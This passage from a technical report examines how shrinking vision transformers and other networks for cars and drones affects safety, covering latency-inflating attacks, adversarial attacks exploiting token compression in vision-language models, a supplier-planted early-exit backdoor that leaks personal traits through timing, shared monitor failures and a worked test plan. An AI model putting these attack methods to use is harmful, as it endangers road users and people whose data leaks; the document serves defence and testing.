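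Quantization is open to a similar attack if the program chooses the precision while it runs. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists QuantAttack, which makes a ViT use high precision for more of its values. A network that always uses eight bits doesn't have this weakness, and neither does fixed pruning, nor ToMe and EViT when they remove the same number of tokens from every image. Attackers can also try to reduce the number of zeros in an ordinary network's activations, since some chips skip zeros to save energy. But in a later study that Gu and colleagues cite, this raised the energy use of image classifiers by at most about 3%.

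### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to limit how many tokens each layer processes. The limit in the last column of the table comes from the average token count on held-out images. When an image exceeds the limit, the network drops the surplus tokens, either at random or by a confidence rule. This removed most of the extra computation for ATS and AdaViT and nearly three quarters of it for A-ViT.

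A limit applies to a crowded junction as well as to an attack, because both need many tokens, so the network may miss small or distant objects at the junction. Goyal and colleagues don't report how accurate the limited networks are, on crowded scenes or otherwise. A higher limit would affect fewer crowded scenes but let an attacker waste more computation.

Stopping inference at a time limit, as UniExit does, keeps the answer on time, but an attacker who lowers the early exits' confidence then reduces accuracy instead of causing a delay.

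Adversarial training gives weaker protection and has larger drawbacks. Hong and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on altered images, including some made by DeepSloth itself. This raised the network's early-exit score under attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44. But accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to about 72%, and most of the retrained versions also exited later on clean images than the original network did. The version trained only on DeepSloth images kept its speed but lost much of its resistance to attacks that cause wrong answers. For A-ViT, Goyal and colleagues report that training against a pool of patches reduced SlowFormer's effect to about a third.

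Cleaning an image first, for instance by compressing it as a JPEG, can remove an attacker's changes if the attacker didn't expect this step. Gu and colleagues describe a test in which the attacker did expect it. The attack, GateDrain, makes devices send more of their images to a shared server. It defeated all twelve cleaning methods and raised the share of images sent from 46% to 99.9%. When the server was already close to full capacity, the slowest responses to other users took about ten times as long. Limiting requests from unknown devices removed most of the delay, but the server then rejected 52% of those devices' legitimate requests, up from 3%.

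### When does a slower network miss its deadline?

The network is only one stage between the camera and the brakes. Suppose it normally takes a share f of the total time, and an attack makes it A times slower. If the stages run one after another, Gu and colleagues show that the total time grows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1).

Take a system that needs 30 milliseconds per frame, 24 of them for the ViT, and has a deadline of 40. Here f is 0.8, and the attack has to make the ViT at least 1.42 times slower to cause a late frame. If running time rose in step with operations, DeSparsify would bring the total to 35.8 milliseconds with A-ViT, 38.5 with ATS and 40.9 with AdaViT. Only AdaViT would miss the deadline, although it was the fastest of the three before the attack in terms of operations. (The example gives all three the same starting time, so that AdaViT runs on a weaker chip.)

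Finishing a single frame 0.9 milliseconds late is usually harmless. If frames arrive every 40 milliseconds, a car at 100 km/h covers 1.1 metres between them. But if every frame is late and the program never skips one, it falls another 22 milliseconds behind every second. The car might then skip frames, stop safely, or go on steering by old information, depending on the rest of its design.

As with early exits, this danger disappears if the chip can run the full network within the deadline, and the attack then only wastes energy. If the chip needs token reduction to meet the deadline, a fixed number of tokens is safer than a varying one.

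The stages after the network can slow down far more. A tracker links the objects in each frame to those in earlier frames, so its work grows with the number of objects. An attacker can slow it by filling the picture with phantom objects. One attack, SlowTrack, made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average and the whole camera system 28 times slower. In simulation, the car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. A detector with a fixed running time doesn't prevent this. In tests on an AGX Orin, detectors that always make the same number of predictions, including the transformer RT-DETR, ran as fast as before, but the tracker that used their output slowed down.

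Limits also help here if they come before the slow step. A defence called TrackShield limits how many objects the tracker compares. Under the SlowTrack attack, this limit alone cut the tracking time from 140 to 13 milliseconds, and rules for removing suspicious objects cut it to 6. The defence didn't restore the tracker's accuracy, which the attack had destroyed. On ordinary video, the full defence lowered a tracking score by about one point out of 57 at a cautious setting, but by 42 points at the strictest.

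### How realistic are these attacks?

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Gu and colleagues describe EVADE, an independent test of four attacks that overload the step in which a detector removes duplicate boxes. The attacks failed on other versions or sizes of the detector, and ready-made patches failed on images from another driving dataset. On a graphics processor, the attacks couldn't produce enough boxes to use up even 100 milliseconds.

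A more worrying attack, SlowPerception, projects patterns into the scene and delayed the perception system by 2.5 seconds on average. A car at 100 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. The attack caused collisions in 97% of cases in a simulator. None of the perception attacks that the survey compares was evaluated in a full road test.

There is even less evidence about ViTs that drop tokens. Goyal and colleagues say that researchers have yet to explore physical attacks, or attacks made without knowledge of the network. They also note that an attack on one method of dropping tokens often fails on another. It may be possible to slow down an unknown ViT with a roadside patch, but no one has demonstrated it yet.

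### Does dropping tokens make wrong answers easier to provoke?

Three studies from 2026 tested whether an attacker can exploit the shortcuts in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Two of the studies seem to contradict each other. In these models, a ViT turns the picture into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the words of the question. To save time, many systems rank the picture's tokens and pass only the highest-ranked to the language model, a step called token compression.

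Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, found that compression makes models more fragile. They added faint random noise to pictures and asked the models whether certain objects were present. The noise lowered accuracy more with compression than without, and the loss grew as the models kept fewer tokens.

They then gave the model the noisy picture but made it keep the tokens it would have chosen for the clean one. Accuracy returned close to its level on clean pictures, so the noise had left most of the needed information in the tokens but changed their ranking, which made the model discard the wrong ones. Bad token choices may explain less of the damage in a plain ViT. When Cha and colleagues corrected them in a test with ToMe, they recovered only a little over half of the loss.

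An attacker can exploit the ranking by making unimportant tokens rank above important ones. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that leaves a model's answers mostly correct when the model uses all its tokens but causes it to fail when tokens are compressed. The difference in accuracy averaged 48% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 2% for ordinary attacks. A model that passes a security test without compression could therefore still fail when it is deployed with compression.

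Gu, Cui and colleagues reported in July that compression can make models more robust (*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, 2026). They measured how often a model refuses harmful requests that come with a picture, and how often it describes things that aren't there. They didn't test small changes to the pixels. With their method, one model's refusal rate rose from 20.4% to 33.7%. On a test of false descriptions, accuracy rose by only 0.75 points.

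The main difference between the studies is their definition of robustness. A model that refuses more harmful requests may still overlook a pedestrian in a noisy picture, so the July result doesn't refute the January one. The January test is more relevant to a car or a drone.

The studies also differ in where the model drops tokens. Both rank tokens by the attention they receive from the words, but Zhang and colleagues drop them at the language model's second layer in their noise test, while Gu, Cui and colleagues get their best results in the middle layers. They argue that by then the words have absorbed the useful parts of the picture. They also use the later half of the words to rank the tokens, while some other methods use only the last word. These details greatly affect safety. On one set of harmful requests, an existing method that drops tokens early lowered the same model's refusal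 rate from 19% to zero, while Gu, Cui and colleagues' method raised it to 31.5%. When they deliberately dropped the tokens most closely related to the words, the model became much less safe.

*Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a cleaner test. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without compression, then attacked the picture and counted the cases in which only the compressed model failed. This happened in 20.4% of cases, averaged over three datasets, four compression methods and four token limits. The rate rose from 12.0% when the model kept 192 tokens to 28.8% when it kept 32. The full model failed in only 6.9% of cases. The attacker needed access to the ViT, but not to the language model, the question or the compression method, which is realistic when a product uses a published ViT.

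In this test, the January attack caused such failures in only 3.2% of cases, although it had more information about the model. The 48% figure therefore depends heavily on the setting, and the size of the risk remains uncertain. But the September study supports the explanation. When Li and colleagues swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for better ones, 42% of the failures disappeared, compared with 17% when they swapped the same number at random.

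They also tried a defence that ranks the tokens in four slightly shifted copies of the picture and averages the rankings. With one compression method, it cut failures from 18.2% to 3.4%, but failures rose to 12.7% once the attacker took the defence into account. The ViT also has to process the extra copies, which uses up some of the time that compression saves.

### What the response time gives away

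Early exits can also leak information. A network responds sooner when it uses an earlier exit, so anyone who can measure the response time can work out which exit it used. Earlier studies have used this to guess the class a network predicted.

In October 2026, Tian, Wang and colleagues went further in *Weaponizing the Exit*, inferring traits unrelated to the network's task, such as the ethnicity of a person whose age the network was estimating. This only works if the supplier has rigged the network in advance so that images with the chosen trait tend to leave at a particular exit. Across ten traits, 79% of the images the attack picked out had the trait, and it found 71% of all the images that had it. The rigged CNNs lost less than 1.3 points of accuracy, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice.

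## How should a shrunken model be tested and guarded before it is used?

Before a small model replaces a large one, engineers should test the exact program they will deploy, on the chip it will run on, and compare its outputs with the large model's, image by image. No test set contains everything a car or drone will meet, so the machine also needs safeguards that keep working when the model fails. Companies already run compressed networks on public roads, but they have published little about how the compression affected safety.

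### Compressed models already on the road

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains teacher models that are too big for a car and distils them into smaller students. Waymo says the students retain the teachers' superior performance, but gives no figures for either. It also reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. That figure is for the whole car, including its lidar, radar and safety checks, so it doesn't isolate how much performance the students lost in distillation.

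NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion weights that turns camera images and navigation instructions into a path for the car. This takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-car computer, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about five metres. The model generates written reasoning only when needed, so its running time probably varies with the scene, as in a network with early exits. Further training in simulation improved its driving by 48.9% over an earlier version of the same small model, so the figure doesn't show how it compares with a larger one.

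Tesla distilled version 14 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which requires a driver who is ready to take over, into a smaller model called v14 Lite. The smaller model is for Hardware 3, a computer in many Teslas built between 2019 and 2023 that can't run the full version. Hardware 3 has half the memory of its successor, Hardware 4, and about an eighth of the memory bandwidth, as Stumpf reports in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers To Overheat*. It is in an estimated 3.5 million cars, or 40% of all Teslas on the road, according to Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026) reports that Tesla began releasing v14 Lite in late June 2026 and released it widely on 21 July. By September it had reached South Korea, according to IT之家's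 *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026).

Evidence on the safety of v14 Lite is limited. Some owners reported that their computers overheated after the update, some reaching 102°C. FSD disengages above 90°C, so the driver suddenly has to take over. Stumpf stresses that these reports are anecdotes, that many owners have had no trouble, and that the cause is unclear. *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) describes an owner's video in which a car running the next version, v14.1 Lite, drives over a log at 51 km/h on a wet, foggy road without braking.

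One video can't show how often this happens, or whether the full model would have stopped. Even crash rates for thousands of cars wouldn't isolate the effect of compression, because Hardware 3 cars also have cameras with 1.2 megapixels instead of 5, according to InsideEVs. To measure that effect alone, Tesla would have to run both models on the same recordings from the older cameras. Owners of these cars need to know how v14 Lite compares with the older software it replaced, because the full model isn't available to them.

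Public crash records don't provide either comparison. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes US reports that list one of Tesla's driving systems as engaged, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from those reports.

It is also unclear which of these systems use a ViT. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that both companies rely on transformers, but a transformer can also process features from a CNN. Waymo doesn't say what type of network processes its camera images, and NVIDIA's diagram shows a video encoder without specifying its type. Models that combine images and language usually contain a ViT, so Waymo's and NVIDIA's probably do too.

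### When the monitor fails together with the model

A monitor checks the model while the car is driving and raises an alarm, or overrides the model, when it detects a problem. Tesla's cars have a monitor for poor visibility, which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor didn't recognise conditions such as glare or dust, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, Full Self-Driving (FSD) also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

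Tesla estimated that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The crashes happened before Tesla released v14 Lite, so they are evidence about monitors, not compression. FSD relies only on cameras, so glare can blind the driving model and the monitor at once.

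Shared failures matter because of how the probabilities combine:

P(unnoticed failure) = P(model fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the model fails).

Suppose the model misses 1% of pedestrians and the monitor misses 5%. If the two fail independently, 0.05% of pedestrians, or one in 2,000, go undetected. If the monitor misses half of the pedestrians that the model misses, 0.5%, or one in 200, go undetected. The monitor catches 95% of all pedestrians in both cases, so only testing the two together reveals the difference.

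The monitor that needs the least computation uses the small model's own confidence, and it is especially likely to fail on the same inputs as the model. Suppose a small model can no longer tell a grey log from a wet road because it computes the same features for both. Its confidence depends only on those features, so it is also the same for both, and no confidence threshold can flag the log without flagging every wet road. A more elaborate monitor that uses only those features has the same problem.

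Compression can also weaken a confidence monitor that worked well on the large model, as it did with Kuang and Wong's four-bit ViTs. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold again for the small model and retest the monitor. A separate monitoring network shares fewer of the model's errors, but it still shares some if it learned from the same images or the same teacher.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes a separate AI-based monitor that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break them. This can stop the car from taking a bend too fast or running a red light. But the monitor may not block a path through an undetected pedestrian, because without that detection the path may break none of the rules. Waymo calls the monitor independent, but its December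 account suggests that the checks rely at least partly on objects the driving model detects.

Waymo considers an independent checking layer essential for driverless cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has tested for years. The argument for the layer doesn't depend on Waymo's motives, but there is no public measurement of how many of the small model's errors it catches.

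A monitor must not raise too many false alarms either, because a car that often brakes for no reason is dangerous and drivers learn to ignore its warnings. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more real failures through. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for counts of both kinds of error and for any trade-offs from attempts to reduce false braking. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

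### A second sensor or a larger model

Radar can detect a vehicle through fog that hides it from a camera, and lidar works in the dark because it measures distance with its own light. But radar gives a coarse picture, and many systems ignore some stationary echoes to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Lidar loses range in dense fog, and a small drone may not be able to carry either sensor. NHTSA has asked Tesla, which began removing radar from its system in 2021, for the material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

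A second sensor helps most if its signal can reach the brakes without passing through the small model. Waymo's perception network combines camera, lidar and radar data, which makes it more accurate. But if distillation damages that network's ability to recognise an object, the three sensors may not help. A simple separate program that brakes when lidar detects something solid in the car's path would still work.

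The small model can also pass doubtful images to a larger one. If the small model takes 15 milliseconds and a large one on the same computer takes 60, a doubtful image takes 75 milliseconds and misses a 40-millisecond deadline. The car can use the large model's answer for a later decision, but it has to do something in the meantime, such as slow down. Similarly, Waymo's vision-language model is too slow for real-time control, so Waymo uses it for advice on situations such as a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be clear but the car should take another route.

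A model on a server can be much larger than one on board, but the car then depends on a connection, and many cars may need the server at once. Suppose 10,000 cars each process 25 frames a second and send 2% of those frames to the server, which is 5,000 images a second. If fog makes the small models uncertain about 30% of frames, the server receives 75,000 a second. A server sized for ordinary demand would fall behind when the cars most need it. Deferral to a server suits tasks that can wait, such as mapping forests by satellite, where an uncertain image can be stored until the satellite next passes a ground station.

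As with TinyDrop, the large model never receives an image that the small one gets wrong with high confidence. If the large model is also sent a random 1% of frames, engineers can learn over many drives which confident mistakes the small model makes, though this won't prevent a crash on the current drive.

### Stopping in time

The last safeguard is to hand control to a person or to stop. At speed v, with a reaction time t and braking deceleration a, a car needs

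d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 100 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 14 + 64 = 78 metres. An alarm one second before impact leaves only 28. In fog with 40 metres of visibility, the car has to slow to about 69 km/h before any obstacle appears, so the monitor has to recognise the fog itself and not wait for the model to miss something.

Handing over to a driver takes longer, because the driver first has to notice the alarm and understand the situation. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to step in. Stopping isn't always safe either. A car that stops in the fast lane may cause a collision, and a drone with a failing vision system still has to find somewhere to land. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback together with the small model,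 including how often the model triggers it. If a small model detects pedestrians as well as the large one but hands over twice as often, the machine may still be less safe.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when it misses a pedestrian in fog. A small model can fail in situations that the large one handled, so evidence that the large model is safe there doesn't automatically apply to its replacement. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. ISO charges for both documents, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a carmaker's tests of a compressed model satisfy them.

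EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the version that runs on board. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report EASA wrote with the company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped development process. Developers first define requirements, prepare data, train the network and verify the result. They then implement the trained model on its target system and verify it again. Under this process, pruning or quantizing a network after training produces a new inference model, which needs its own verification.

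*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that developers must also define the conditions under which the network has to work as expected. Those conditions may need to be narrower for a small model. For example, a drone maker might approve the small model only for daylight flights and keep the large one for night flights.

A draft handbook on machine learning from ECSS (2023), which sets standards for European space projects, includes a scheme for testing models after "post-training optimization", a term that usually covers pruning and quantization. Such tests are especially important for satellites because operators can't easily repair a model after launch.

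Much of the aviation framework isn't yet binding. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a first formal proposal and plans for a second in 2026, which would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, this work builds on the second issue of the agency's machine-learning guidance.

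In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when problems appear. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the hardware version of every affected car and for any performance comparisons between versions or configurations. A carmaker that had compared its small model with the large one before release would already have such results.

The developer has to choose and justify a limit on how much recall the model may lose, because a requirement to verify the model again doesn't set one.

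### A worked test plan

Suppose a carmaker wants to replace its large pedestrian-detection ViT with a distilled, eight-bit ViT-Small. The engineers write down their limits before they see any results. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real limit would depend on which errors the car's other systems can catch.

| Test | Compared with | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the compiled model | Same model on the development computer | At most 0.1% of detections differ |
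| Recall at night | Large model, same images | Loss below 1.5 points, with 95% confidence |
| Recall for children at night | Large model, same images | Measured loss of at most 3 points |
| Recall in all conditions | Best rival with the same running time | At least as high |
| Unknown objects on the road | Large model with its own monitor | No more objects that model and monitor both miss |
| Running time in a hot car | 40-millisecond deadline | No late frame in an hour |
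| Rare dangerous cases | – | No failure in 3,000 |

The rival model in the fourth row might be a hybrid such as FastViT, trained on the same images. If it does better, the engineers should use it even if the ViT-Small performs almost as well as the large model.

The first test uses the compiled model, because the program that prepares a network for a chip may combine operations, round differently or run some layers at another precision. AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology* recommends comparing the quantized model with the original, then comparing the chip's output with the quantized model's output on an ordinary processor. If accuracy falls, these comparisons show whether quantization or the chip is responsible. Horizon Robotics' *Deployment Consistency Analysis* describes a similar layer-by-layer comparison. If all the layers agree but accuracy is still too low, engineers should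 first check the image preparation, such as the order of the colour channels.

AMD illustrates its tolerance with a model whose accuracy may fall from 85% to 84%. Such a limit on average accuracy isn't enough for a safety test, because DeiT-Small with four-bit weights would just meet it despite losing more than four times as much accuracy on severely corrupted images as on ordinary ones.

For the second test, the engineers collect images of 4,000 pedestrians at night, each from a separate encounter. They set both detectors to produce the same number of false alarms, because a detector can always find more pedestrians by reporting more objects.

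| | Small model detects | Small model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Large model detects | 3,560 | 120 |
| Large model misses | 80 | 240 |

The large model detects 92% and the small one 91%, a loss of 1 point. With b = 120 and c = 80 for the two kinds of disagreement and n = 4,000, the standard error of this loss is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.35 points.

The upper 95% limit is 1 + 1.645 × 0.35 = 1.58 points, just above the permitted 1.5, so the small model hasn't passed yet, although its measured loss is only 1 point. If the engineers doubled the number of pedestrians and found the same proportions, the upper limit would fall to 1.41 and the model would pass.

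The engineers then look at who the 120 pedestrians were. Suppose the test includes 400 children, and only the large model detected 26 of them, while only the small model detected 4. Recall for children has fallen by 22/400, or 5.5 percentage points, so the small model fails the third test. The engineers could add more footage of children at night to the distillation set and try again. They should make the same comparison for cyclists, wheelchair users and distant pedestrians, and for rain, fog and glare. For footage without labels, they can count the predictions that changed and have people inspect a sample. They can estimate how many changes to expect by chance by comparing the large model with a retrained copy of it.

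The engineers also need images that differ from the training set, such as recordings from another city or with a dirty lens. They can add artificial fog in steps to find where performance starts to fall. To test for unknown objects, they can place logs, mattresses and lost cargo on a closed track and count how many both the model and its monitor miss. It helps if the system produces a list of detected objects. As Understanding AI explains, engineers can then check that stage separately, which is harder in a system that goes straight from pixels to steering.

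Engineers should measure the model's running time in a hot car, with all other programs running and crowded scenes in front of the camera. They should record the longest time taken on any frame and the temperature at which it occurred. An average or a 99th percentile isn't enough, because at 25 frames a second, the slowest 1% of an hour's frames is 900 frames. If the model has early exits or a varying number of tokens, they should also force it to take its slowest route.

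For the last test, the engineers collect 3,000 rare cases, such as people lying on the road. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If a shrunken model passes all n test cases, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n. A perfect score on about 3,000 cases therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.1%. With one failure, engineers would need about 4,740 cases to support the same limit.

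The test cases have to be independent and resemble those the car will meet. If the 3,000 images come from only 60 scenes, and the model tends to pass or fail a whole scene, the limit on the failure rate is closer to 4.9%. Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high for a large fleet. If 10,000 cars each meet one such case a week, that rate means ten failures a week, which the monitor and the other sensors have to catch.

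Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when many versions of the model have been tried. If 20 unsafe versions each independently have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The engineers should therefore tune the model on one set of images and keep another for the final test. They can then run the small model in a few cars without giving it control, and record where it disagrees with the software driving the car. A new compiler or camera can change the results even if the weights stay the same, so the engineers have to repeat the tests after each such change.
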